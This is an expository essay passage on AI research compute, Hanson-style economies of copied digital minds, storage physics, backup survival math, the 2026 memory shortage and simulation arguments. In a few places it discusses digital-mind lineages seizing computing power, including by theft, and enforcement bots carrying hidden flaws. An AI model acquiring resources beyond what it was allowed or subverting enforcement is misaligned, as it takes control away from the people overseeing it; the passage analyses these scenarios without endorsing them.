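The companies could also agree to slow AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power, and expects Anthropic's own numbers to change if the industry coordinated to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Someone would need to verify an agreement to slow down, because companies can use the same chips for research one day and to serve customers the next.

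### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

So far s has been a single number, but research needs computing power both to produce ideas and to test them. Once programs can do the work of human researchers, a company can use its chips to run either more artificial researchers or more experiments. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company uses only 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to run artificial researchers, compared with 35 percent for experiments and 20 percent for generating training data.

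Whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45**

In this formula, L is research labour, human or artificial, and K is the computing power used for R&D. A hundred times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress about 13 times as fast. Under the formula, adding labour always speeds up progress, but each additional unit helps less than the one before.

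A more general version allows for labour and computing power being better or worse replacements for each other:

**speed = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here L and K both start at 1. As ρ approaches zero, this approaches Greenblatt's formula. When ρ is negative, even an infinite number of researchers can't raise the speed above 0.45^(1/ρ) times the original without more chips. This limit depends heavily on ρ. It is 2.2 times the original speed when ρ is −1 and 54 times when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is positive, there is no limit.

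In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, using a decade of data from four AI companies. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, the two appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models, the two appeared to be complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The largest models had grown so fast that a company with many more chips might not be able to run many more full-scale experiments.

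The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, a clever researcher can learn a lot with a few chips. If ideas have to be tested at full size, OpenAI's 2024 R&D budget would have covered only about a dozen tests on the scale of GPT-4.5, and having more researchers would not have raised that number.

Forethought, which takes a software explosion seriously, has answered the bottleneck argument by pointing out that researchers can adapt. They can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully, and every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. The efficiency point is a good one when the stock of chips is fixed, because the largest training run can't keep growing either, so full-scale tests would at least not become scarcer. But nobody has had to do AI research with a fixed stock of chips, because companies have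 always had more on the way. The historical data therefore can't show how inventive researchers would be in a real shortage.

### If computing power is the bottleneck

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what follows if only experiments limit progress in algorithms. They wanted to forecast the time horizon, a measure that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to track AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months.

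Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and E the computing power for experiments. The model makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ / A^β, so more experiments speed progress up, and past progress makes new ideas harder to find. Growth can be steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction rise equally fast, which gives

**growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E**

The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of A and the computing power for training. If a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, and training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D, then

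**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D computing power**

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so if R&D computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast. Better algorithms can't compensate, because developing them depends on the same supply of chips.

The model works only if γ stays the same as AI models get bigger. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training. However, the line bent slightly downward for the largest models, and the researchers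 didn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

Under OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. If computing's share of the economy levelled off, new computing power would double every 23 months instead of every eight. If R&D then slowed in proportion, the time horizon would eventually double every 20 months instead of every seven.

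These delays follow from the assumption about bottlenecks, which rules out a software explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues say themselves. If artificial researchers turn out to be good substitutes for experiments, the forecast will fail once there are enough of those researchers.

### Faster research in 2026

According to Tadepalli, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the previous year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. But a company can also speed up its research by putting more resources into it, so faster progress doesn't show that each experiment still yields as much as it used to.

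Tadepalli thinks METR's figure for AI's share is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast if effective labour doubled while R&D computing power quadrupled, as Anthropic's total spending on computing does each year. Labour would account for 38 percent of that increase, measured in doublings.

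On that view, much of what looks like AI speeding up its own development comes from companies moving money into chips, which they can do only while investors and customers keep paying. Tadepalli concludes that governments that want to slow AI development should restrict R&D computing power. Such a limit would work much less well if Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right and labour can replace experiments.

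Even if research brings large returns, the minds doing it may not want to continue. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, Max More remarked that very fast minds might find other pursuits as interesting as raising their own intelligence. As long as the gains are large, these other interests would hardly slow redesign, because redesign helps with almost any pursuit. A mind that planned to spend five centuries composing music would still benefit from giving a tenth of its computing power, for the first year, to a redesign that doubled its speed. If the same effort made it only a hundredth of a percent faster, it would need a thousand years to recover the computing time, so it would get more composing done by skipping the redesign.

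## Copied minds and their descendants

A digital mind with spare computing power can use it to run copies of itself. A copy needs no upbringing or schooling and can start work at once. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, analyzed how this would affect an economy, and he later wrote a book about it. His main case is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would.

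Hanson supposed that emulations would arrive before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person. That now looks unlikely, since AI has advanced quickly while nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy, so it applies to other digital minds too.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't care whether there are more of her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. When lawyers earn much more than an emulation costs to run, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same offer then goes to the next copy, and copying continues until the wage drops to the lowest she would accept.

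Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour, running a copy of one costs $10 an hour, and each doubling in the number of lawyers cuts the wage by 30 percent. The wage reaches $10 after six and a half doublings, when there are about 90 times as many lawyers. Even if most of the original lawyers refuse to work for so little, the wage still falls to $10, because a few willing ones can supply all the copies.

Gizmodo quotes Hanson's account of where wages would settle, which amounts to

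**wage = cost of hardware + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + premium**

A worker's wage includes a premium, which is the extra pay needed to get two good workers to compete for the same kind of job. It also has to cover the cost of training, and copying makes that part tiny. A human lawyer whose training cost $400,000 has to earn an extra $5 an hour over 80,000 hours of work to pay for it. If 10,000 copies share that cost and each works the same number of hours, each has to earn an extra twentieth of a cent an hour.

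Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. This would require about 1,000 scanned people to be competing for jobs and engineers to have about 1,000 useful ways to adjust a mind.

Such wages buy little beyond the computing power that the job requires. An emulation that works 12 of every 24 hours it experiences needs hardware for all 24, so it has to earn twice the hardware's hourly cost for each hour it works. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by short-lived copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when the work is finished. They would cost a half or a third as much because they need no rest. He also expects emulations to use fewer computer aids than better-paid workers would, because employers buy fewer tools when labour is cheap.

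Wages would fall further if other equipment multiplied more slowly than minds, because each additional worker would have less equipment to use and would add less to output. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* contrasts the world's computing power, which doubles every few years or faster, with the American railway network, which would be extremely hard to double. Human wages might rise before they fell. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first make human workers more productive and later replace them.

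### Speed, numbers and growth

Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. A mind that runs a thousand times faster costs a thousand times as much per hour but does a thousand times as much thinking, so each thought costs the same. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical, which would fit a fifty-year career into 18 days.

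Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The world's AI chips together perform about 10²³, so they could run 10 million to 100 million minds at human speed, or 10,000 to 100,000 at a thousand times human speed.

Memory requirements could reduce these numbers. Hanson's 1994 paper assumed that a mind needs 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, about as much as 1,600 H100s contain. Those chips could run the mind hundreds or thousands of times faster than a human, so a mind run much more slowly would leave most of their processing power idle. Several slow minds could share the chips by taking turns, if each were kept in cheaper storage while it waited.

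Hanson expects far larger populations, with about 1,000 original people having billions or even trillions of copies each, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. A billion copies of each would make a trillion minds, which would need at least 10³⁰ operations per second to run at a thousand times human speed. That is about five times what conventional chips at their efficiency limit could perform on solar power from a tenth of the Earth's land. Hanson's emulations would have to run more slowly or use reversible hardware, which he expects.

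Like Binder, he expects much faster growth once labour is no longer scarce. His estimate depends on how quickly factories can produce workers. In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argues that output might double in a month, a week or less if factories made the computers that workers run on as fast as they make other machines.

Hanson also relies on history. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold or more. Econlib (2008) quotes his conclusion that a similar jump would bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. But speeding up a fifteen-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives a range of three weeks to three months. Two past jumps are also weak evidence for a third. In the best case that Binder found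 using known industrial methods, the economy doubled every four to eight months, so reaching Hanson's figures would require much better factories as well as cheaper workers.

Hanson thinks emulations would have enormous room to grow before natural resources limited them, but an economy that doubled every month would use up that room fast. It would grow by a factor of 17 million in two years. If energy use started at today's world total and grew in proportion to the economy, waste heat would warm the Earth by 6 degrees after about nine months. If it started at the 25 gigawatts that AI data centres use now, the same warming would take about nineteen months.

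### A pool that fills in a week

Copying a program takes much less time than building a computer to run it. Suppose one lineage, meaning a mind and all the copies descended from it, uses 1 percent of a fixed pool of computing power and doubles every day. It needs 2 percent after one day and 64 percent after six, and it fills the pool before the seventh day is over.

More generally, if the lineage starts with a share s, doubles in a time d, and draws on a supply that doubles in a time D, then

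**time to fill the pool = log₂(1/s) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)**

| Supply of computing power | Time for a lineage with 1%, doubling daily, to fill it |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.64 days |
| Doubles every year | 6.66 days |
| Doubles every month | 6.9 days |
| Doubles every week | 7.8 days |
| Doubles every two days | 13.3 days |
| Doubles every day | never |

If the supply of computing power doubles every year, the pool fills only 26 minutes later than it would with a fixed supply. Starting with a pool a million times larger would delay this by 20 days. Once the pool is full, the lineage can grow only as fast as the supply.

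The calculation assumes the lineage can get hold of the other 99 percent. If someone else owns it, the lineage has to rent, buy or steal it.

### Three ways to use more computing power

In Hutter's account, a society of software minds that gained computing power could run everything faster, but that alone would not make anyone in it cleverer. In the 1998 debate about his own essay, Vinge called the result of running uploaded people faster "weak superhumanity", because the people themselves would not become much greater.

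The society could instead add more minds. Each would have as much computing power as before, so none would be more intelligent. A larger society might invent things faster, and an ant colony does seem more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that such gains continue indefinitely. He sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more people take part in them.

Individuals can become more intelligent only if each mind gets more computing power relative to the world it deals with. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't can think longer about everything it observes. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can conclude from the same information. The mind also needs a program that makes good use of the extra computation. Some search programs eventually find the best possible answer, but many learning programs stop improving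 before that.

Emulations would have trouble using this third option. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of adjustments to them. More chips would make an emulation faster without giving it a better brain. The economy he describes could therefore grow a millionfold without producing a mind that reasons much better than the best human thinkers. Growth would come mainly from adding workers and machines, and Hanson expects innovation to matter less than it does today.

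### Which minds would multiply

Hutter argues that in a society of many independent minds, those that try to acquire computing power will usually end up with more of it than those with other aims. As they spread and the others disappear, most minds will soon want to compete for resources, and will avoid hostility only when they wouldn't gain from it. Hutter points out that modern societies have mostly replaced war with economic competition, because modern wars usually hurt both sides.

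In Hanson's version of the argument, selection would favour whichever lineage earned the highest long-term return, not the minds that copy themselves most eagerly. Minds that made copies merely because they liked having them would be numerous for a while, but would lose out to lineages that made copies only when the copies paid for themselves.

Even a small difference in saving could produce a large difference in size. If one lineage reinvests everything and doubles each month, while another of equal initial size spends a tenth of its potential growth on pleasures, the first doubles 60 times in five years and the second 54 times. The first is then 64 times as large. If doubling took a year, reaching the same gap would take sixty years. If growth stopped and property were secure, the second lineage could spend its income on pleasures forever without losing anything to the first.

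Hutter also expects competition to breed increasingly intelligent minds if the computing power available to each one grows. This seems to conflict with Hanson's picture of minds that can barely afford to run. Which of them is right depends on how much more a mind earns when it has more computing power. Suppose that

**value of a mind's work ∝ cᵃ**

where c is its computing power. A second copy uses twice as much computing power and, if there is work for both, doubles the output. Doubling the computing power of one mind multiplies its output by 2ᵃ. If a is 0.5, that is only 1.4 times, and competition favours many small minds. If a is 1.2, it is 2.3 times, and competition favours a few large ones.

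In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom make the same argument about well-being. Someone who wanted as much well-being as possible would build vast numbers of tiny minds if well-being grows more slowly than the computing power a mind uses, and a few giant ones if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

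### Keeping the numbers down

Low wages for copies don't force everyone into poverty. As Econlib summarises Hanson's view, people could live well from land, machines and other property while digital minds lived on their wages. Someone who owned 1 percent of the pool of computing power could use it all to run one very large mind. Other lineages could not legally take that share, however fast they multiplied. People who prefer fewer and richer lives therefore don't need everyone else to agree with them, as long as their property is secure.

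That security might have to last a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might happen on digital timescales. While a person lived for 80 years, minds running a thousand times faster would live through 80,000 years. If they had one revolution per century of their own time, the person would have to survive 800 revolutions.

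Minds that own nothing would need public support, but that support couldn't last if anyone could create more recipients. If the number of minds doubled every month while the money for a basic income doubled every year, then after a year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice as much money. Each would receive about one two-thousandth of the original amount.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that human societies would also restrict reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They suggest parents might have to get a permit or post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs. If each new mind required a bond of b, a community with wealth W could have at most W/b minds, so its population could grow only as fast as its wealth. Creators might also have to share their vote with their copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying voters.

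Such rules would be difficult to enforce. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent wages from falling so far, but says this would require strong surveillance. If only some countries banned copying, it would go ahead elsewhere, and people could hide copies even under a world government. A territory with 0.1 percent of the world's computing power that stayed outside an agreement would overtake the rest of the world in 11 months if its computing power doubled every month and everyone else's doubled every year. An agreement therefore has to cover almost all computers or stop outsiders from building many more.

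Bostrom and Shulman think governments would need to monitor any privately owned computer that could run a mind. A digital inspector could search the computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then delete its memory of everything else. Rival powers could also jointly design "treaty bots", minds committed to enforcing an agreement. This would fail if one side could build in a hidden flaw that the other couldn't find.

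Unclaimed resources in space would make agreements harder to keep, because a group that reached them first could soon outgrow everyone else. The danger would be smaller once groups expanded beyond the solar system, where travel times prevent anyone from growing so quickly.

Hutter recognises that his argument might not apply under a single world government or if one mind controlled everything. He thinks such a government might have to abolish privacy and severely restrict freedom. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that controlling digital minds tightly to keep them obedient and their culture close to ours "looks a lot like slavery". He also thinks low wages needn't make emulations miserable, since they could live without hunger, sickness or physical pain.

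Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would give 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds that benefit from them especially efficiently, and 0.01 percent to human beings. If the Sun's output were divided this way, each of today's eight billion people would have more power than the world's present electricity supply. The hard part would be making the arrangement last when digital minds vastly outnumbered people.

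### Colleagues or competitors

Copies can help with redesign work by doing research, but they use computing power that could otherwise run experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, if all the researchers are digital, progress is fastest when they use 55 percent of the research computing power and experiments use the other 45 percent. Adding researchers beyond that point slows progress, to about a quarter of its maximum speed when they use 99 percent.

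Most copies in a competitive economy would do whatever work paid best, which might not be research. A lineage that kept an improvement secret could recover its research costs by growing faster than its rivals, after a delay given by the payback rule. But secrets would be hard to keep, because a thief who stole one copy of a researcher would have everything the researcher knew.

Research that makes minds more efficient wouldn't necessarily let each one think more. If a redesign halved the computing power that a worker needed, running one would cost half as much, and copying would become profitable again. The pool would soon contain twice as many workers, each with half as much computing power as before. If copying were effectively limited, the same redesign could instead let every existing mind do twice as much thinking.

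## Storing memories, records and backup copies

A mind that thinks more has more to remember, and every bit it keeps takes up matter that could have gone into a processor. Energy is a much smaller problem. As Lloyd explains, the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, not for holding one, and a hard drive keeps its data when unplugged.

A mind that recorded a million bits per second for 80 years would accumulate 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 315 terabytes. Erasing all of it at room temperature would take at least 7 microjoules, which is less than a human brain uses in a millionth of a second.

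Storing the record costs far more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* prices a 30-terabyte flash drive at $22,600, so the record would cost about $240,000 on flash and $13,000 on hard drives. Running the mind at human speed takes 0.5 to 5 H100s by the estimates of brain speed that Hutter cites, or $15,000 to $150,000 at the 2023 price.

A mind running a million times faster would fill the same store in 42 minutes. In a year it would fill 4 million terabytes of hard drives, which would cost $160 million. Its processors would cost at least $15 billion, but it would always need the same number of them, while its record would keep growing. If drives and chips both last five years and prices stay the same, after 94 years replacing the drives would cost as much as replacing the chips.

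### How much matter a bit needs

Lloyd saw no physical reason why each atom couldn't store a bit. At that density, the record of a life would weigh a quarter of a microgram, compared with seven or eight kilograms on today's hard drives. Computers in the 1990s used billions of electrons for each bit because large groups of particles are more stable and easier to control. Dense memory is also slow to search. Ten grams of matter could hold 10²³ bits, but reading them one at a time at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

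Some bits will change by accident. For an even chance that every bit of the life record survives a century, each bit would need a half-life of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years, or 18 million times the age of the universe. Nobody can build or test a memory that good, so engineers store extra bits that let a computer find and correct errors. The extra bits need more matter, but the corrections take little energy. If each bit flips once a decade on average, correcting the whole record takes at least another 7 microjoules per decade.

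Erasing a kilogram of memory that stores one bit per atom would take at least 29,000 joules at room temperature, about half of what a phone battery holds. Reusing memory is therefore much easier than finding another kilogram of matter. A swarm around the Sun at 300 kelvins could erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. If it stored bits at that rate instead of erasing them, it would fill all the usable matter in the solar system in less than four hours, even at one bit per atom.

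Minds that stored only their experiences could run much longer before they ran out of space. A mind that records a million bits per second stores one bit for every billion to ten billion operations. If the swarm used all its power to run such minds at the Landauer limit, and each operation erased ten bits, as Forethought assumed, their records would fill the solar system in about 4 million to 40 million years.

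### Why a fixed memory leads to repetition

A mind with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If each state depends only on the one before, the mind must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. With ten bits, this happens within 1,024 steps. With the 10¹⁵ bits that Hanson assumed for a human mind, the number of states has about 300 trillion digits.

If the universe allows only 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bit operations in total, as Krauss and Starkman calculated, even a 400-bit memory has enough states to avoid repeating one before the energy runs out. Repetition matters only if thought can continue forever, as in Dyson's scheme.

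Even then, Krauss and Starkman would not count endlessly reshuffling the same data as life, though they allowed that it might be some kind of existence, "even nirvana".

Information from outside, or random events, can keep a mind from repeating an exact cycle. Its history as a whole might then never repeat, just as the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern although there are only ten different digits. But the mind would still have only 2ᵐ possible states, so eventually every new moment would be a copy of an earlier one. The mind couldn't notice this, because it couldn't remember enough of its past to compare.

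Avoiding exact repetition takes very little extra memory. To be in a different state at every step up to step t, a mind needs only log₂ t bits, so it has to add one bit each time its age doubles. A counter would meet this requirement, but a mind that relived the same day with only the counter changed would hardly be having new experiences. To remember everything it has lived through, a mind needs storage in proportion to its age, which no finite supply of matter can provide forever.

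### Lasting forever with a few more copies

Anything that faces the same risk every year will eventually disappear. At 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent after a century and about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years.

One way to escape this is to keep reducing the risk. Under a formula in *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), something with a 10 percent risk of being lost in its first year has a 77 percent chance of lasting forever if that risk falls by about 40 percent each year. Another way is to keep adding copies. Eubanks imagined an owner who starts with one hard drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year, the data has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever.

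Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that the number of copies can grow much more slowly than this. Let µ be the chance that one copy fails in a year. If copies fail independently and the owner replaces them quickly, the chance that all N copies fail in the same year is µ^N. The chance of lasting forever is then

**P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …**

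where N(t) is the number of copies in year t. If the number never changes, every factor is the same number below 1, and P is zero. P can be above zero only if the yearly risks µ^N(t) add up to a finite total. For this it is enough that

**N(t) grows like logₐ(t), with a between 1 and 1/µ**

The yearly risk then falls faster than 1/t, which is just fast enough.

Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with two copies and adds two more when the record is 10 years old, two more at 100 years, and so on.

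| Age of the record | Copies | Chance of losing them all before the record is ten times as old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 9% |
| 10 years | 4 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 years | 8 | 0.009% |
| 1 billion years | 20 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 10³⁴ years | 70 | about 10⁻³⁵ |

The record has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever, and nearly all the risk comes in the first ten years. If the owner added only one copy each time, the risk would be about 9 percent in every row. Since the number of rows has no limit, the record would certainly disappear eventually.

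Seventy copies of a life record, at one bit per atom, would weigh less than 20 micrograms, and 10³⁴ years is the least time that experiments show protons to last. The owner would also have to replace the tenth of the copies that fail each year, which means that each surviving copy has to produce about 0.11 new ones. (The paper's formula gives a larger number because it divides by the share of copies that fail instead of the share that survive.)

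The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If half of them are always lost together, the owner needs about twice as many. Even if the owner had to square the number, 4,900 copies would be enough for 10³⁴ years. But if one event could destroy every copy, and its yearly chance never falls, no number of copies is enough. If that chance is one in a million, the record has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million.

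Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to matter far more than the chance of every copy failing separately. The system that detects and replaces lost copies might also fail, so it needs backups too. A large collection of copies might also attract terrorists. In the example, six copies already reduce the risk of all of them failing separately to one in a million a year, so an owner facing an equal shared danger would gain more from moving the copies farther apart than from making many more. Copies around different stars would be safer from a common disaster, but they would always be years out of date.

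### Keeping a result or working it out again

Storage can also save computation. A computer that keeps a result doesn't have to work it out again, and the best choice depends on how soon someone will need it:

**longest wait worth storing = operations to redo the work ÷ (bits stored × operations that cost as much as keeping one bit for a year)**

An H100 rented for $2 an hour can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per dollar. A hard drive that costs $40 per terabyte and lasts five years stores a bit for about 10⁻¹² dollars a year, the price of about 4 million of those operations. If an AI model has a trillion 8-bit parameters and took 10²⁶ operations to train, each of its bits took about 10¹³ operations to produce, and storing the model for over two million years would be cheaper than training it again. By contrast, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes one operation, and a computer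 can redo it faster than a hard drive can find the stored answer.

Companies that run chatbots often have to choose between storing results and computing them again. For each token (a word or part of a word), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations and produces about 2.6 million bits of intermediate results, which it uses again for every later token. If a user leaves and comes back, the company can reuse those bits if it kept them. Otherwise, it must process the whole conversation again.

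The company can keep memories, records and backup copies on hard drives, which store bits as magnetised spots on spinning disks. It can also use flash, which traps electrons in tiny cells and is much faster. The fastest choice is DRAM, a computer's working memory, but it loses its contents when the power goes off. The DRAM prices in the table come from *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026).

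| Where the company keeps the bits | Price per terabyte | Operations that cost as much as one bit for a year | Longest wait worth storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | $40 | 4 million | 5 days |
| Flash | $750 | 70 million | 7 hours |
| DRAM, October 2025 | $4,350 | 400 million | 70 minutes |
| DRAM, September 2026 | $24,000 | 2 billion | 13 minutes |

These waits are rough estimates, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and memory also needs servers and electricity. But they explain why AI companies want so much storage. Huxiu's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an investment analysis, calls flash drives a "token battery" because they store the results of computing that a company has already paid for.

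Deleting a result takes fewer resources than storing it when the result is bulky, easy to reproduce or unlikely to be useful again. The savings grow as processors improve faster than memory. A reversible computer can undo such a result with no lower limit on the energy used, but it can't undo data it received from outside, so it must either store that data or use energy to erase it.

### The memory shortage of 2026

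Memory and processors already compete for the same money. The price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, mainly because AI data centres were buying most of the supply. The biggest manufacturers had also moved production to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, leaving less memory for other uses. Herbst quotes the head of the Taiwanese memory maker Team Group warning that soon "even money can't buy goods", and reports a forecast that worldwide smartphone shipments will fall by 16.7 percent this year.

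The higher prices have so far produced little extra memory. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, but shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It forecast that their total capital spending would grow by half in 2027. On those figures, the money left for processors, buildings and everything else would fall by about 9 percent.

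Hard drives, which hold about 80 percent of the data in the cloud, are also in short supply, although their prices have risen much less. Huxiu reports that their price per gigabyte rose by 14 percent in the year to mid-2026, after falling for years. Demand for the large drives that data centres use is growing by 40 to 50 percent a year and supply by 30 to 35 percent, leaving a gap of about 300 million terabytes in 2026. About 75 minds running a million times faster than a human, each recording a million bits per second of its own time, would fill that much storage in a year. Only three companies make hard drives, and the two largest plan to fit more data onto each drive rather than make more drives. One of them, Seagate, has sold most of its drives through 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*).

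Flash may become cheaper before DRAM does. In October TrendForce still expected flash prices to rise by 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). By late November it predicted a small fall at the start of 2027 and a larger one from the spring (Kwon, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, 2026). Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders, partly because they couldn't get enough processors to go with the memory, while manufacturers were on course to make 25 to 30 percent more flash. TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce through 2027, with prices levelling off in the second half, so its August estimate of memory's share of spending now looks too high.

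The manufacturer SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach large-scale production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that earlier memory booms always ended when new supply arrived.

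## Simulating past and possible worlds

Some owners of computing power may want to replay history instead of only storing records of it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) uses the term "ancestor simulation" for a simulation of everyone who has ever lived. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors want to run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in one ourselves. The argument depends on an advanced civilisation having enough computing power to run huge numbers of ancestor simulations.

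### All human thought in a millionth of a second

Bostrom's estimate covers only the computing that human brains do. Extrapolating from nerve tissue in the retina gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole brain, while counting the connections between neurons and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years on average. Bostrom uses these figures to estimate that all human thought so far has taken 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations.

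For the computer, he uses Bradbury's estimate that a machine with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Then

**10³⁶ operations ÷ 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁻⁶ seconds**

By Bostrom's high estimate, one ancestor simulation would take about a millionth of the machine's power for one second. His inputs actually multiply to about 15 times as much, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, which raises the maximum to 15 millionths. An error of that size doesn't undermine his argument. The table uses the corrected figures.

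| Computer | Operations per second | Time to do as much computing as all human brains so far |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips now | 10²³ | 5,000 to 5 million years |
| Conventional chips at their efficiency limit, on solar power from a tenth of the land | 2 × 10²⁹ | 21 hours to 2.4 years |
| Planet-sized computer | 10⁴² | 15 billionths to 15 millionths of a second |

These figures are amounts of computation, and no machine could finish a history that quickly. People have existed for at least 200,000 years. To simulate that in one second, each mind would have to run six trillion times faster than normal and, by Sandberg's rule about signal delays, fit into a space five thousandths of a millimetre across. At a thousand times normal speed, a history would take 200 years, and the planet-sized computer could run about 400 trillion histories at once.

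### The world around the brains

Simulated people also need something to see and touch. Human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so delivering that input takes little computing compared with running a brain, but working out what the input should be could take far more.

If a program calculates everything, finer detail takes much more computing power. When it divides space into a grid, halving the spacing gives eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work rises 16-fold. Beane and colleagues pointed out in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012) that physicists at the time could simulate the fundamental forces only in volumes about a millionth of a billionth of a metre across. They also asked what signs a rigid cubic grid would leave in our own universe. The tightest limit came from the highest-energy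 cosmic rays, which imply that any such grid must have a spacing of less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that simulators would have no reason to use a uniform grid. They could leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

Computers are an exception, because people build them to turn microscopic events into results that people can check. A simulation may therefore have to track every logic element in every computer. In 2003 Bostrom thought this would add almost nothing to the computing required, though he noted that machines might one day take more computing to simulate than brains. That may soon happen. By his estimates, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second. If the total arithmetic performed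 by the world's AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will exceed the lower figure in about two years and the higher one in nine or ten. Tracking the chips' logic elements might take a thousand times as much computing as the arithmetic, which would already put the computing required near the top of that range.

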